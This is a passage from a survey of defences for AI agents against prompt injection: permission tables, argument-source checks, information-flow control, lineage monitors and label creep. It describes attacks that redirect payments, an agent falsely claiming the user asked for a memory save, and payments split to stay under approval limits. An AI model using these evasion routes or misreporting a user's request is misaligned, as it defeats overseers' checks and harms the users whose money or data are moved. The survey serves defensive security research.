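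In AttestMCP, a permission table limits what such a call can do. Trusted code fills in the table at the start of the session, before the agent reads any untrusted text, and the agent can't add to it. Each entry names a session, a tool and the arguments the tool may receive. If the table allows payments to V-17 of up to 50 euros, the server rejects an injected payment of 2,000 euros but accepts one of 40. Narrower entries reduce this risk.

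Checking the signature and the table takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. Deciding in advance what a task will need is harder. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that denying every tool missing from the initial plan would leave legitimate tasks unfinished. It instead requests permission for a missing tool and then checks the arguments each time the agent uses it.

Maloyan tested AttestMCP together with five other mechanisms in 847 attack scenarios, using models from 2024. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 53.7% to 12.4%. Because the test combined all six mechanisms, it doesn't show how much the signatures contributed.

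Leong found the same limit with signed memory records. An attacker who gets a legitimate program to sign a harmful instruction has a valid record, much as a publisher's signature can cover false passages.

### Calls that don't serve the user's purpose

A matching digest shows that the call is the approved one, but not that the user needs it. A person or model reviewing a trusted description of the call may notice that it doesn't fit the task, but this review takes time and leads to some mistaken refusals. Software can also check where the call's arguments came from.

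*ToolFence* describes a user asking an agent to make a payment using details from a file. A message from another source tells the agent to send the money to a different account. The agent still calls the expected payment tool, so checking the tool's name doesn't catch the change. *ToolFence* specifies which source each argument must come from and checks the actual value before the call runs. For the accounts agent, the bank account would have to come from the supplier record. This wouldn't help if the supplier's own invoice inflated the amount, because the invoice is the correct source for the amount.

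Information-flow control applies this idea to the whole system. It labels data by how trustworthy or confidential they are, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and blocks calls that break the rules for those labels. It can stop injected text from influencing a payment even if the model follows the injected instruction.

Information-flow control can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. *SPA* (2026), which describes an agent that plans its calls before running them, tested the agent on AgentDojo with and without this control. With planning alone, only four attacks succeeded. Adding information-flow control stopped those four but reduced the baseline share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from plans that passed untrusted tool output to a tool requiring trusted input. The accounts agent does this whenever it copies an amount from an invoice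 into a payment.

Ma and Schmid found a similar trade-off with CaMeL, which tracks both the agent's steps and its data. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with SecureClaw's 59. A newer design does better on a different benchmark, where *APPA* reports no successful attacks in 720 cases and task completion of 64.2% to 76.7%. More permissive configurations completed at least 90% of tasks but let 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeed.

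A defence that uses another model also adds a direct charge. *SPIDES* (2026), an information-flow system for browser agents, estimates a cost of $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the main model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. That extra cost is reasonable for a large payment, but not for one of 20 euros if checking the supplier record would be enough.

### Policies that allow too much

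The executor enforces the policy's decision even if the policy is wrong. All four of SecureClaw's remaining failures on AgentDojo were actions that the policy allowed, including a workspace action that the agent carried out on the wrong object. Fatmi leaves the user's intention out of Faramesh's guarantees because judging it would make decisions less predictable and harder to replay.

Some policies leave a gap because they trust the agent's account of a call. In one scenario from Kodathala and colleagues, the agent claimed that the user had asked it to save something to memory. The policy allowed such requests without approval, so the attack succeeded against every design they tested. The gateway should check its own records to decide whether the user made a request, and ask the user if it has no record.

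A company can write narrower rules, naming the people and objects that each action may involve. This takes staff time, and every exception the rules don't cover produces a refusal or another prompt. Among payments, it makes sense to start with those where a mistake would be large or hard to reverse.

### Harmless calls that add up

Several calls can each be acceptable and still do harm together. Suppose the policy requires approval only for payments above a threshold *t*. An agent can stay below the threshold with every payment and still send a large total:

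*aᵢ* ≤ *t* for every payment *i*, but *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *aₙ* > *t*.

Kodathala and colleagues had the scripted agent try to send 500 dollars to a known payee in ten payments of 50 dollars. With no limit on the total, the attempt succeeded every time against every design. It never succeeded when the gateway also counted recent actions and required a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes.

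The limit has two drawbacks. An honest agent processing a stack of invoices will reach it quickly, and the employee then has to respond because standing permissions can't satisfy the new request. An agent could also stay under the limit by spreading the payments over an hour, so the accounts department needs a daily budget as well.

Adding up amounts doesn't help when the harm comes from moving data. In the example of the agent that copied raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, sending the file to the auditor looked harmless. Hossain and colleagues address this with a monitor that records lineage, meaning which earlier data each file came from. If the agent creates file *z* from inputs *x*₁ to *xₖ*, the monitor records at least all of their sources:

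*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*xₖ*)

Before the agent sends a file, the monitor compares the file's lineage with the user's instructions. It returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and the executor blocks the call unless the result is "allowed". The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When Hossain and colleagues used it to block calls by one agent, the share of harmful actions that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks.

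Some of that loss is hard to avoid, because the monitor keeps every input's lineage even if the agent copied nothing from it. For example, a file with only summary totals could inherit the restrictions on the raw rows. The company would need a reviewed rule stating that totals are safe to send.

Showing the lineage to a person is less reliable. In the study with 80 volunteers, people who saw a summary of the consequence still approved 7 of 30 harmful requests that depended on links across several steps, the same number as people who read a full log of the events.

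### Data that leak through permitted reads

Many systems let an agent read files without approval because reading changes nothing outside the system. But once a supplier's bank details are in the model's context, the model can repeat them in its answer or in a message to another agent, even if the system later refuses a payment.

SecureClaw's references reduce this risk but don't remove it. Of the 16 AgentLeak cases that still leaked, 15 leaked in the final answer. The system's summaries deliberately reveal some information because the model needs it to plan. Ma and Schmid compared summaries of 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one secret. In 35 pairs, including all 12 where the secret was near the start of a message's text, the summaries also differed, so the model could have learned something about the secret.

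The protection that references give also depends on finding every private field. When Ma and Schmid made the system miss 1% of these fields at random, private values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked cases, and when it missed 20%, they leaked in 85. Protecting too many fields did much less harm. The system still completed about 82% of tasks when it wrongly treated up to 20% of ordinary fields as private, so it is sensible to protect a field when in doubt.

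Information-flow control can restrict where private data go after the model has read them, but the labels it attaches to data tend to spread, a problem called label creep. If the accounts agent reads one confidential record, a cautious system marks the agent's later output as confidential, along with the work of any agent that receives that output. The system may then block harmless calls because of a record that had no influence on them.

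Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without using language models. They varied the number of agents, the connections between them and the tools each agent had. They measured the loss of usefulness as

*loss* = tool calls that introduce or run under a high-sensitivity label / all tool calls.

Direct connections reduced the loss, because fewer agents had to pass confidential data along. Adding agents also helped, and so did giving only a few of them the sensitive tools. But in a fully connected system, the number of connections to monitor grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Even with an ideal layout, labels spread to other calls.

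Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label when information is safe to release. Someone has to decide what is safe, and a mistake can release private data. The decision is fairly easy for routine invoices, because the agent needs the supplier's number, the amount and the due date, and the executor can add the bank details after the last check.
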